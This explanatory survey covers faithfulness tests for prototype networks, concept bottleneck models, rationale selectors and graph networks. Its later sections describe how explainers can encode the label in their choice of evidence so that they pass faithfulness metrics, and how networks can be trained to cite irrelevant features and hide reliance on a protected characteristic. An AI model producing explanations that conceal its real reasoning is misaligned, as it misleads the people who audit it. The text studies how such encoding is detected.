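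Swapping parts avoids this difficulty because it compares the support for two species. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a similar species. They tested two versions of their own network that differed only in whether the parts could exchange information. The swapped part still favored the original species in 86 percent of the edits when parts could exchange information, and in 3 percent when they couldn't. This means that in the first version, most of what the network attributed to a part came from the rest of the bird.

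### A network built from isolated parts

That network, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into up to six parts without using part labels and encodes each one separately. It compares each part with a prototype of the same part for every species. It also compares each pair of parts with a prototype for that pair, so any joint evidence appears in the explanation under both names. The score for a species is exactly the sum of these terms:

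score = sum over parts + sum over pairs of parts

Cross-part conflation is zero by construction, and retained evidence is 6 percent. Accuracy on CUB is 91.9 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for the version whose parts exchange information and 92.1 percent for an ordinary classifier with the same underlying network. The drop in accuracy is larger on aircraft, at about 3 points. Finding and encoding the parts takes about 3.5 times as much computation as running the ordinary classifier.

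An exact sum does not prove much on its own, since ProtoPNet's last layer is also an exact sum. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore tested whether a part's reported contribution predicts the effect of removing it. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other networks. The 0.94 comes from deleting the part's tokens, which matches how IsoPartFormer works. Painting over the part's pixels instead gave 0.90 for IsoPartFormer.

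Ordinary deletion and insertion curves would have missed the difference. On those, IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer are almost tied, although PDiscoFormer's conflation is 43 percent.

The guarantee applies only after the network has divided the photograph into parts, and that step uses the whole picture. When Tomczyk and colleagues let the network find the parts again after each removal, the correlation for the part terms alone fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Putting the bird on a background from another photograph changed the prediction in 21.5 percent of cases, slightly more often than in the version with leaks. Isolation also does not reduce the gap between distance and visible likeness. For example, an isolated wing still contains any compression trace that lies inside it.

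A pilot study with 33 people gave mixed results. The tasks came from HIVE, an earlier test of whether people can use visual explanations. In one task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. They were right 43 percent of the time with IsoPartFormer, 40 percent with Grad-CAM heat maps, 39 percent with ProtoViT and 25 percent with PDiscoFormer, the same as guessing. IsoPartFormer's lead was statistically significant only over PDiscoFormer. People's choices also matched the network's own prediction most often with IsoPartFormer, at 52 percent against 47 for ProtoViT, but this is a difference of only about five of the 99 answers per method.

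In the other task, participants judged from a single explanation whether the network was right. They did best with Grad-CAM, reaching a balanced accuracy of 65 percent. With IsoPartFormer they reached 53 percent, close to chance. The paper reports this result only in its supplement. Its main text suggests that faithful explanations make a network's decisions easier to anticipate, but the pilot is too small to support that.

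### Is isolation too strict?

The audit counts any help from outside a part as leakage, but people often use context to judge a part too. Someone who saw only a small square of brown feathers might not know whether it came from the wing or the back. A birdwatcher judges the length of a bill against the size of the head, and it would be odd to say that the birdwatcher was therefore not looking at the bill.

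Whether it is a fault for the network to use information from outside the highlighted part depends on what the display leads people to believe. A highlighted wing next to a prototype wing suggests that the wing's appearance alone produced the score. If the network also needed the body to interpret the wing, an accurate display would highlight the body too. Conflation measures how far the display falls short of this, and a designer could fix it by changing either the network or the display.

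High retained evidence is harder to defend. A network may need the body to interpret the wing, but it cannot interpret a wing that is painted over. If the score stays high for reasons other than a constant, the network has inferred the wing from the rest of the bird. The inference may be sound, since a red-winged blackbird still has red shoulders when a branch hides them, but a viewer will think the network detected the wing itself.

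IsoPartFormer's pair terms show that a network can use some context openly, and they raise accuracy on CUB by about a percentage point. Surprisingly, accuracy was 91.8 percent whether or not the two parts of a pair could exchange information. Looking at the parts separately and then considering them together seems to be enough for naming birds. Other tasks may depend more on context. In a medical scan, for example, the position of a spot can matter as much as its appearance, but IsoPartFormer discards each part's position by centering the part before encoding it.

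### Five links to test in medical images

Doctors would be an obvious audience for explanations of this kind. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, surveyed 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging and analyzed 101 of them closely. Only 26 of the 101 explain predictions by showing image parts or whole cases, and 4 of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. Most of the others show a few hand-picked images, check whether heat maps overlap with lesions that experts have marked, or report scores for the prototypes themselves. (The 101 studies overrepresent new designs, so the proportion in routine applications could be different.)

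Le and colleagues propose testing five links between the image and the doctor's decision. The last column gives an invented example for a chest X-ray.

| Link | Test | Result that would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype branch to prediction | Switch off all the prototypes, if the network also uses other information | The diagnosis stays the same |
| Region to prototype | Remove the highlighted region | The similarity score stays high with the shadow on the lung painted over |
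| Prototype to prediction | Remove the prototype | The diagnosis does not depend on the shadow prototype |
| Prototype to clinical concept | Ask experts to check the prototype | The prototype matches a text marker in the corner of the film |
| Explanation to clinician | Compare doctors' decisions with and without the explanation | Doctors do no better than with the prediction alone |

Even if a prototype responds to exactly the region shown, it may have no effect on the diagnosis, and a prototype that does drive the diagnosis may mean nothing to a doctor. Of the four studies that test faithfulness, one checks only whether the prototype responds to the region shown, and the other three check only how the prediction changes. Only one study in the survey compares clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations.

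In a network like ProtoPNet, the link from prototype to prediction is mostly arithmetic. Removing a prototype lowers the class score by its weight times its similarity, regardless of what the similarity was based on. Testing a network by removing prototypes one at a time could therefore produce a good result even if all the highlighted patches were in the wrong place.

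## Do the concepts in a concept bottleneck mean what their names say?

A concept bottleneck model gives scores for named qualities, such as "curved beak", and a person who disagrees with a score can change it. With a prototype network, the viewer sees an image patch and has to guess which quality of the patch mattered.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which a concept predictor scores each named concept and a label predictor turns the scores into a label. In its medical example, the concepts describe a knee X-ray (bone spurs, a narrowed joint space) and the label is the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change its score, and the label predictor then recalculates the severity. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary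 network.

There are several ways to train the two steps. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In joint training, both steps learn together by minimizing

label loss + λ · concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for knees but only 0.01 for the birds in CUB. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same two values and warns that its results depend heavily on them.

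On CUB, joint training gave 80.1 percent species accuracy and independent training gave 76.0 percent, while an ordinary network reached 82.5 percent. The jointly and independently trained models both predicted about 97 percent of the concepts correctly, so the four extra points from joint training may not come from more accurate concepts. Koh and colleagues explain that joint training can modify the concepts to improve label prediction.

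How much room there is for this depends on what the label predictor receives. A hard score is a plain yes or no, and a soft score can be any number between 0 and 1. A concept embedding model, a design from 2022, passes on a list of numbers for each concept. It computes one list for "present" and one for "absent", then mixes them according to the soft score p:

list passed on = p · (list for "present") + (1 − p) · (list for "absent")

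The user sees only p and can correct it to 0 or 1. But the network computes both lists from the image, so the label predictor can receive very different lists for two birds with the same p.

### What a score of 0.83 can carry

Imagine four equally common species and a network with one soft concept.

| Species | Curved beak? | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown thrasher | Yes | 0.83 | 1 |
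| Cactus wren | Yes | 0.97 | 1 |
| Clay-colored sparrow | No | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brewer's sparrow | No | 0.10 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the "curved beak" score is right for every bird. A reader will take a score of 0.83 to mean that the network is fairly sure the beak is curved. But the label predictor can learn to predict "cactus wren" for scores above 0.9 and "brown thrasher" for scores between 0.5 and 0.9, even though both species have curved beaks.

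Suppose a person examines a thrasher, sees that its beak is definitely curved, and raises the score from 0.83 to 1. The correction is accurate, but it changes the model's prediction from right to wrong.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect in a small experiment where the label was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. With λ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept.

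They also proposed a measure of the leak. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for concept models, use it in this form:

leakage = max(0, I(score; label)/H(label) − I(true concept; label)/H(label))

H is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and I is how many of those bits the score or the true concept removes. With four equally common species, H is 2 bits. The true answer about the beak halves the possibilities, which removes 1 bit. The soft score also separates the thrasher from the wren, so it removes 1.5 bits on average. Leakage is therefore 1.5/2 − 1/2 = 0.25 with soft scores, and zero with hard scores.

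A score can pass this test without depending on the beak in the image. Suppose a network identifies the species from the tail and then outputs whether that species usually has a curved beak. Its hard scores match the labels perfectly and its leakage is zero.

### Labels that reward recognizing the species

The usual version of CUB encourages this shortcut because it assigns the same concept labels to every image of a species. A network that recognizes the species can therefore get every concept right without detecting whether any of them is visible.

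Saralajew and colleagues compared these lists with the labels that annotators gave to individual photographs. The two agreed on about 82 percent of the photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that annotators were certain about raised agreement to 84 percent but discarded nearly half of the pairs. Some features were out of sight, and some annotators marked features that the photograph does not show. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a feature that the species list marks as absent. This can happen when only a minority of the birds have the feature, for example one sex.

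Agreement looks even worse in a second comparison. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) considered 17 attributes and, for each, only photographs whose species list includes that attribute. The annotator had marked it in 57.5 percent of them. This figure excludes the easy agreements that a feature is absent.

Saralajew and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a network can score well above 82 percent on the species lists only by using signs of the species. Each photograph's labels came from a single annotator, and the vote that produced the lists removes some of that person's mistakes, so a network that judged every visible feature correctly could agree with the lists more often than the annotators did. But it could not see hidden features, such as legs behind a branch, and concept accuracies of 95 percent or more allow few errors on those features.

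Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the concepts predict a bird's species by training classifiers on the annotators' labels, without the photographs. The best one identified 37.5 percent of the birds, whereas concept models commonly exceed 70 percent. Saralajew and colleagues treat their figure as a rough reference, not a ceiling, because cleaner labels would raise it and because soft scores can legitimately contain details that yes-or-no labels omit, such as a belly being pale yellow. Even so, roughly half of the concept models' accuracy needs another explanation.

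### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Some of the information the network uses to predict the species bypasses the displayed scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from those scores and compared its predictions with the network's.

| Network | Labels used in training | Network's own accuracy | Probe on the displayed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
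| Plain bottleneck | Species lists | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept embedding model | Species lists | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Plain bottleneck | Individual photographs | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Concept embedding model | Individual photographs | 67.5% | 52.2% |

The label predictor of a plain bottleneck should receive only the scores, so its 3.6-point gap in the first row probably reflects the limits of the probe. The embedding model's 7.2-point gap in the second row is only twice as large. Its 15.3-point gap with per-photograph labels is much better evidence of a bypass. When the probe received the internal lists instead of the displayed scores, it reached 68.6 percent, recovering all of the missing accuracy.

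The rest of the extra accuracy comes from the scores themselves. To trace it, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each score could depend on. They trained networks on the concepts alone, then measured how well a probe could identify the species from the scores.

| Largest area behind a score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
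| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the scores predict the species about as well as the annotators' labels do. Most of the extra information in an ordinary network's scores therefore seems to come from outside a small patch. Some of that information is legitimate, since a bird's size or wing shape can't be judged from a few feathers. The networks also differ in more than patch size, so the 29-point drop only approximately measures the contribution of information from outside the patch.

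Training the 33-pixel network on the species as well as the concepts made its concept scores more useful for identifying the species but less accurate as descriptions of the bird. The species accuracy recoverable from the scores rose from 43 to 55 percent, while concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 percent.

A standard bottleneck computes each score as a dot product between an image vector and a concept vector. In another experiment, Saralajew and colleagues removed the effect of length by fixing both vectors' lengths at 1. Concept accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.6 percent, but species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 percent. The lengths had carried a lot of information about the species that concept accuracy did not measure.

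### The head in place of the wing

When a score depends on only a small patch, we know exactly which patch produced it and can check where the evidence lies. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the 33-pixel network's patch was within about 34 pixels of the body part that the concept describes.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on species lists | Trained on individual photographs |
|---|---|---|
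| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A network trained on one list of concepts per species mostly uses the head to predict concepts about the wing and tail. This is sensible given the labels, because heads are distinctive and anything that identifies the species predicts every concept on its list. A network trained on labels for individual photographs relies less on this shortcut, but still makes almost no use of tails and legs.

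The next test works for any network. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the image that a concept describes and recorded the change in the concept's score. In the embedding model, the score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases. A user watching the scores would see almost no reason for the new prediction.

Small changes near the top of the scale can be misleading, because a fall from 0.99 to 0.956 reduces the underlying log-odds by a third. But this doesn't easily explain why blurring an unrelated part lowered the score by 0.031, nearly as much as blurring the right one. Saralajew and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, concept scores kept 87 to 90 percent of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

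This undermines corrections by hand, because a person who changes the "red wing" score after looking at the wing may be changing what the label predictor uses as evidence about the head. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the evidence a person would inspect, but they did not test corrections.

### Birds with one feature changed

Blurring removes a feature, and the resulting image may look unlike any training photograph. Bader and colleagues instead replaced one feature with another, for instance by giving a blue jay a yellow crown. A network that detects the crown's color should output yellow, while one that identifies the bird as a jay and outputs the attributes listed for that species will output blue.

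Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when given such a request. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the jay and one of another bird with a yellow crown, and used the second to guide the first during the early steps. For each combination of species and feature, they made 500 images and kept the 50 that another model scored highest for the new feature. People then checked samples and rejected unreliable combinations. The dataset, SUB, has 38,400 images covering 33 species and 768 combinations.

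SUB has two scores. S⁺ is the share of images in which the network reports the inserted feature, and S⁻ is the share in which it does not report the removed one. A network that always answers "absent" gets 0 percent on S⁺ and 100 percent on S⁻. If a network answers at random, its two scores add up to 100 percent on average, however often it answers "present", so comparing the sum with 100 is a useful check.

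| Who or what judged the images | S⁺ | S⁻ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 190.8 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 132.9 |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 40.8 | 51.6 | 92.4 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 34.3 | 54.0 | 88.3 |
| A separate network for each concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 100.4 |

Bader and colleagues emphasize that every network detects the inserted feature less than half the time, but this could happen just because the networks rarely output "present". That would not explain the sums for the two standard bottlenecks, which are worse than random answers of any kind would give. These two networks tend to report the removed feature and miss its replacement, as expected if they reproduce the species list. On ordinary CUB photographs, they get about 96 percent of these concepts right.

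The embedding model looks better here, but its advantage may not hold in other tests. Alshami and colleagues tested six concept models on SUB, including a copy of the embedding model that they trained themselves. All six had an S⁺ between 28 and 34 percent, and each model's two scores summed to between 82 and 92. The embedding model was within both ranges, with scores of 32.6 and 52.3.

Generated images could confuse networks for reasons unrelated to the altered feature. Measuring concept accuracy on generated images of unaltered birds would show how much of the failure comes from the images themselves. But there is no obvious reason why unfamiliar images would lead networks to predict the removed feature rather than the inserted one, and people had no trouble with the images.

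### Accurate concepts and scattered heat maps

Alshami and colleagues ran several other tests on the same six models. Three of the models send hard scores to the next stage, and the other three send soft scores or lists. On CUB, five of the six reach a concept accuracy of 95 or 96 percent.

To see where the evidence for a concept lies, the benchmark uses the energy pointing game. A post-hoc method produces a heat map for the concept, and the score is the share of positive attribution inside the region that annotators marked:

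score = positive attribution inside the region / all positive attribution

If a heat map for "curved beak" puts 30 units on the beak and 45 elsewhere, the score is 30/75, or 40 percent. The best of the six models also scored 40 percent on CUB with Grad-CAM, the default method of Alshami and colleagues. The table gives the range across the six models for three attribution methods. PartImageNet and Pascal-Part are collections of photographs with object parts marked.

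| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

All three methods give low scores on the last two datasets. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because many parts in these datasets are small, and a heat map spread evenly over the picture would score only the fraction of the picture that the region covers. On CUB, the measured share of the evidence in the right place is a third or two thirds, depending on the method.

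The models' ranking is even less stable. A soft model called MCBM comes last on CUB with Grad-CAM and ties for first with input × gradient. The rank correlation between those two methods is −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. The energy pointing game tests the network and the heat map together, so either could cause a low score. The patch test by Saralajew and colleagues avoids this problem but works only for networks built from local patches.

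### The price of closing the leak

Purity, a new measure in CBM-Bench, measures whether one predicted score matches each true concept clearly better than the others do. The benchmark computes the variation of information, V, between a true concept and a predicted score, which is the total uncertainty that remains about each when the other is known. It converts V into an agreement of 1/(1 + V), then subtracts the second-best agreement from the best. If the best score matches the concept perfectly, its V is 0 and its agreement is 1. If the second-best score is unrelated to the concept and each is present in half of the images, its V is 2 bits and its agreement is 1/3, so purity is 0.67.

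The same perfect network would get a lower purity on data where concepts are rare or always occur together. If each concept appeared in only 1 percent of images, two unrelated concepts would be 0.16 bits apart, giving an agreement of 0.86 and a purity of 0.14. If black wings and black tails always occurred together, both predicted scores would match either label equally well, and purity would be zero. Purity scores are therefore comparable between networks on one dataset but not across datasets.

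Within each dataset, the hard models had higher purity than the soft ones and almost no leakage. The drawbacks of using hard models depended on the concept list.

| Dataset | Accuracy of hard models | Accuracy of soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concepts predicts the correct class about 12 percent of the time, so the hard models do nearly as well as the concepts allow. The soft models exceed that limit by about 60 points while predicting 98 or 99 percent of the concepts correctly. Most of their accuracy must come from information that the concept names do not express.

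CUB's concept labels are assigned by species, so a network can predict them by recognizing the species instead of detecting each concept. The leakage formula does not count this. The hard models appear to avoid the trade-off entirely on CUB, but a leakage score near zero there is compatible with everything that Saralajew and colleagues found.

Alshami and colleagues also combine three measures into an "intervention risk", meant to indicate how far users can rely on corrections:

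risk = leakage + (1 − energy pointing score) + (1 − purity)

The paper calls this risk measure a heuristic, and it involves no actual corrections. For the embedding model on CUB, switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM would lower the risk by 0.27 without any change to the network.

### The case for some leakage

Few concept lists are complete. If a list of animal features omits scales, a network limited to that list will have trouble recognizing reptiles. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a network with an incomplete list needs some other source of information to be useful, and that leakage does no harm if corrections to the concepts still work.

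He demonstrated this on CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A bottleneck without leakage identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A hybrid network with the same 22 concept scores and 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3 percent, with almost the same concept accuracy. It also identified more birds as he corrected concepts.

That last result depended on how the networks were trained. Several leaky networks, including a hybrid with ordinary joint training, stopped responding to corrections when the concept list was incomplete. If the unnamed values already identify the species, the label predictor can largely ignore the concept scores. To address this, Espinosa Zarlenga sets every concept score to its true value during training and adds a penalty if the network still gets the label wrong. This trains the label predictor to use true concept values when they are supplied. For an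 embedding model, the penalty added only about 10 percent to the training time.

He calls leakage benign if it satisfies two conditions:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Y is the label, X is the image and C is the true concepts. The network's representation of concept i has a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it does not change, and R is all the remainders together. The first condition requires R to contain all the information the image gives about the label beyond what the concepts give. The second requires C̄ᵢ to contribute what the true concept would, given the other concepts (Ĉ₋ᵢ in the network and C₋ᵢ in reality). The thrasher's score of 0.83 fails the second condition because a correction overwrites the species information along with the beak information.

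To examine in what sense the hybrid is less interpretable, Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the label predictor for each species. The hybrid and the bottleneck without leakage shared 4.31 of the five on average, about as many as two bottlenecks trained from different starting points (4.45). Without the additional penalty, the overlap was 2.01.

This shows that the named concepts have large weights, but not that they determine the label, since five weights of 1 add up to 5, while 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25. The unnamed values seem to matter a great deal, since they account for about 26 points of the hybrid's accuracy. A user who sees only the 22 concepts has a partial explanation, as Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges. He replies that a bottleneck without leakage would explain no more and would be wrong more often. That is a good reason to choose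 the hybrid, provided that its users know the explanation is partial.

### Telling harmless leakage from harmful

Parisini and colleagues describe a case in which a network recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the network learns to encode signs of spread in the score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly alters the evidence about spread. If the network kept that evidence in a separate value marked "other", correcting the grade would leave it intact, and the doctor would know that something besides the named concepts had influenced the recommendation.

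*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that additional information about the label can be useful if the designer controls it, but that a score for one concept should never carry information about another. The second claim seems right for corrections, since changing the score for "curved beak" should not also change what the network has recorded about the wing.

Correcting concepts on real images would provide better evidence than leakage scores or weights. Espinosa Zarlenga's corrections on CUB use the species lists, so each one gives the model information about the species even when the photograph doesn't show the feature. A stricter experiment would use concept labels for individual images, correct one concept at a time, and compare the change in the model's prediction with the change an expert would expect. Harmful leakage would appear as true corrections that make the prediction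 worse, as with the thrasher.

To measure how much the unnamed information affects the labels, a researcher could also replace the unnamed values with their averages and count how many labels change. If few do, the displayed concepts are close to a full explanation, but if most do, the display should include a warning. Repeating the corrections on images from another hospital or camera would test whether the unnamed information is sound, like a missing concept, or an accident of the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such accidents are a serious concern but regards them as a problem for neural networks in general. They are a particular problem for someone using a concept model, because correcting the listed concepts can't fix them.

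None of these tests shows what a score responds to in the image. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) attaches example image parts to each concept so that a person can inspect its meaning. The network cuts an image into parts, matches each part to a stored example, and takes the concepts from that example as hard scores. A user who finds a wrong concept attached to an example can relabel or delete the example, which corrects every later prediction that would have used it. According to Saralajew and colleagues, however, the network treats each CUB photograph as a single part, so a user cannot tell from the examples whether "red wing" comes from the wing or the head.

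## Can an explanation pass the tests without describing the model's reasoning?

A concept network can correctly predict "red wing" by identifying the bird's species from its head. Similarly, a rationale model can encode the label in its choice of words, because the part that selects them processes the whole text.

### The first word or the last

Suppose a selector may keep only one word of each film review. The predictor receives that word in its original position, with every other word masked. The selector keeps the first word if the review is positive and the last word if it is negative.

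| Review | What the predictor receives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "The acting is warm and funny" | "The", in first position | Positive |
| "The plot is dull from start to finish" | "finish", in last position | Negative |

The predictor only has to check which end of the review the word came from. If it gives the first review a 0.98 probability of being positive using only "The", sufficiency is 0, the best possible score. Masking "The" as well might lower the probability to 0.5, for a comprehensiveness of 0.48. Both scores are good, although "The" has nothing to do with the tone of the review.

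A reader would notice that "The" is a poor reason, but a model can use the same code with words that look like reasons, for example by selecting the first adjective of a positive review and the last adjective of a negative one.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that training the selector and predictor together can reward the selector for encoding the label in its choice of parts. Suppose the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are classes. If training also penalizes long selections, the best solution never selects more than one part. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, each image has 784 pixels and there are only ten classes, so the choice of a single pixel could signal the digit.

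L2X, a 2018 method that trains the two parts together, learned a code like this although no one intended it to. It classified 96.0 percent of the digits correctly using one pixel from each, while a network given the whole image classified 97.8 percent correctly.

To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues replace the predictor with EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on images in which a coin flip decides whether each pixel stays visible. The coin flips don't depend on the image, so the pattern of visible pixels contains no information about the digit, and the classifier has to learn from the pixels' values. Their own selection method, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way. BASE-X, a control, uses the same optimizer as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

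| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With L2X's pixels, EVAL-X does little better than chance. The middle rows are harder to interpret because some of the drop may come from unfamiliar input. Coin flips during training leave about 392 pixels visible, so EVAL-X's training includes almost no selections that are much smaller.

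In recognizing an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75 percent with its own predictor to 54 percent with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came next at 2.29. These rankings suggest that REAL-X selects medically useful regions, but a radiologist can't tell from a region whether the network used it.

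### Relevant evidence with the switch left out

A selector can also select relevant evidence but omit the input that made it relevant. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a network predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, the network relies on a scan of the heart. If the test is normal, it relies on a chest X-ray. An explanation that includes only the scan or the X-ray omits the troponin result, which determined which of the two the network used.

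*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) illustrates this with three coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. The label matches a nine times out of ten when c is 1, and b nine times out of ten when c is 0. The misleading explanation cites a or b, whichever was relevant, but never c.

ROAR, the test that removes the cited evidence and retrains, gives this explanation the best possible score because the two remaining coins carry no information about the label. EVAL-X also scores it higher than some honest explanations. The EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the probability that EVAL-X assigns to the true label, using only the cited value. Since *a* matches the label 70 percent of the time, an explanation that always cites *a* scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. The misleading explanation cites *a* only in cases where *a* matches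 the label 90 percent of the time, so it scores 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44.

Puli and colleagues say that an explanation "encodes" the label if the fact that the selector chose certain parts is informative about the label even after we know the values of those parts. In the film example, perhaps half of the reviews that begin with "The" are positive, but all of those in which the selector kept "The" are. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for this additional information:

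STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(selection; label | cited values)

I is the mutual information, and Puli and colleagues set α to 20.

| Explanation | EVAL-X | Hidden information I | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues then found encoding in REAL-X itself. They combined pictures of cats or dogs with colored patches, using color as a switch that determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X had to select one of four patches, and it always selected the relevant animal, leaving out the color. No single patch could have shown both the animal and the color, so the one-patch limit is at least partly responsible. In Jethani and colleagues' tests on artificial data, REAL-X could select more inputs, and it always included the one that acted as the switch.

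STRIPE-X needs good estimates of several probabilities, and any error in the penalty is multiplied by twenty. It can also test explanations that a model writes in words. Puli and colleagues gave short reviews to the language model Llama 3. Each review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives as they were or swapped them. They asked the model to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70 percent of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

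### One red node

A graph neural network gives each node of a graph, such as an atom in a molecule, a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of neighboring nodes. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from it, much as a rationale model predicts from selected words.

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) call a subgraph R a trivial explanation of the label that a classifier g gives to a graph G if g(R) = g(G) and no smaller subgraph of G gets that label. For several popular designs of self-explainable graph neural networks, they prove that a network with perfect accuracy and all-or-nothing selections minimizes its training loss exactly when its explanations are trivial.

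Consider the rules "some node is red" and "every node is red". A graph of three red nodes satisfies both, and so does any one of its nodes alone, so one red node is a trivial explanation under either rule. If a graph has no red nodes, both rules reject it, and any single node explains why. The two rules therefore have identical trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree. (Azzolin and colleagues' own proof uses "some link exists" and "every node has a link".)

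They measure faithfulness with a score from Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, which also warns that the existing metrics for graphs are not interchangeable:

Suf = exp(−s)

Nec = 1 − exp(−n)

Faith = 2 · Suf · Nec / (Suf + Nec)

Here s is the share of random changes outside the explanation that alter the label, and n is the share of changes to the explanation itself that alter it. Faith is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is zero if either score is zero. A perfect explanation has a Faith of only 0.77, because Nec can't exceed 0.63.

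These are the scores for citing one of three red nodes, when each change deletes or recolors a single node.

| Rule | Change | Suf | Nec | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some node is red | Delete or recolor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every node is red | Delete | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every node is red | Recolor | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Azzolin and colleagues use a graph with several links and the rule "some link exists" to prove that trivial explanations can score zero. For the rule "some node is red", one red node is a complete reason. It scores zero only because other red nodes also satisfy the rule, just as "dull" scored zero in the review that also contained "tedious". For the rule "every node is red", the same explanation leaves out most of what the rule checks, yet it scores higher when the test recolors nodes.

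A stricter kind of explanation, called a prime implicant, must keep its label no matter how much of the original graph is added back. In a triangle, one link is enough to explain "some link exists" but not "every node has a link", because adding back the third node without its links would break the second rule. Prime implicants therefore distinguish the two rules, but they can be very large and take too long to find. When the label depends on whether a particular pattern is present, such as a certain group of atoms in a molecule, a trivial explanation of the pattern's presence is already a prime implicant.

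### Explanations from irrelevant nodes

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations that, unlike trivial ones, contain nothing the rule uses. In the paper's artificial dataset, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, which don't affect the label. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node for positive graphs and the green node for negative ones. The classifier then predicts the label from the selected node's color, as the predictor in the earlier example did from the position of a word.

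Azzolin and colleagues prove that five existing designs can reach the lowest possible loss this way. They then deliberately trained three kinds of network to give such explanations. On the colored graphs, all three stayed at least 99 percent accurate while citing the green and violet nodes almost perfectly. On image, molecule and text data, the networks learned to cite features such as background pixels or punctuation, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. A company that controls the training could use this to hide, for example, a network's reliance on a protected characteristic.

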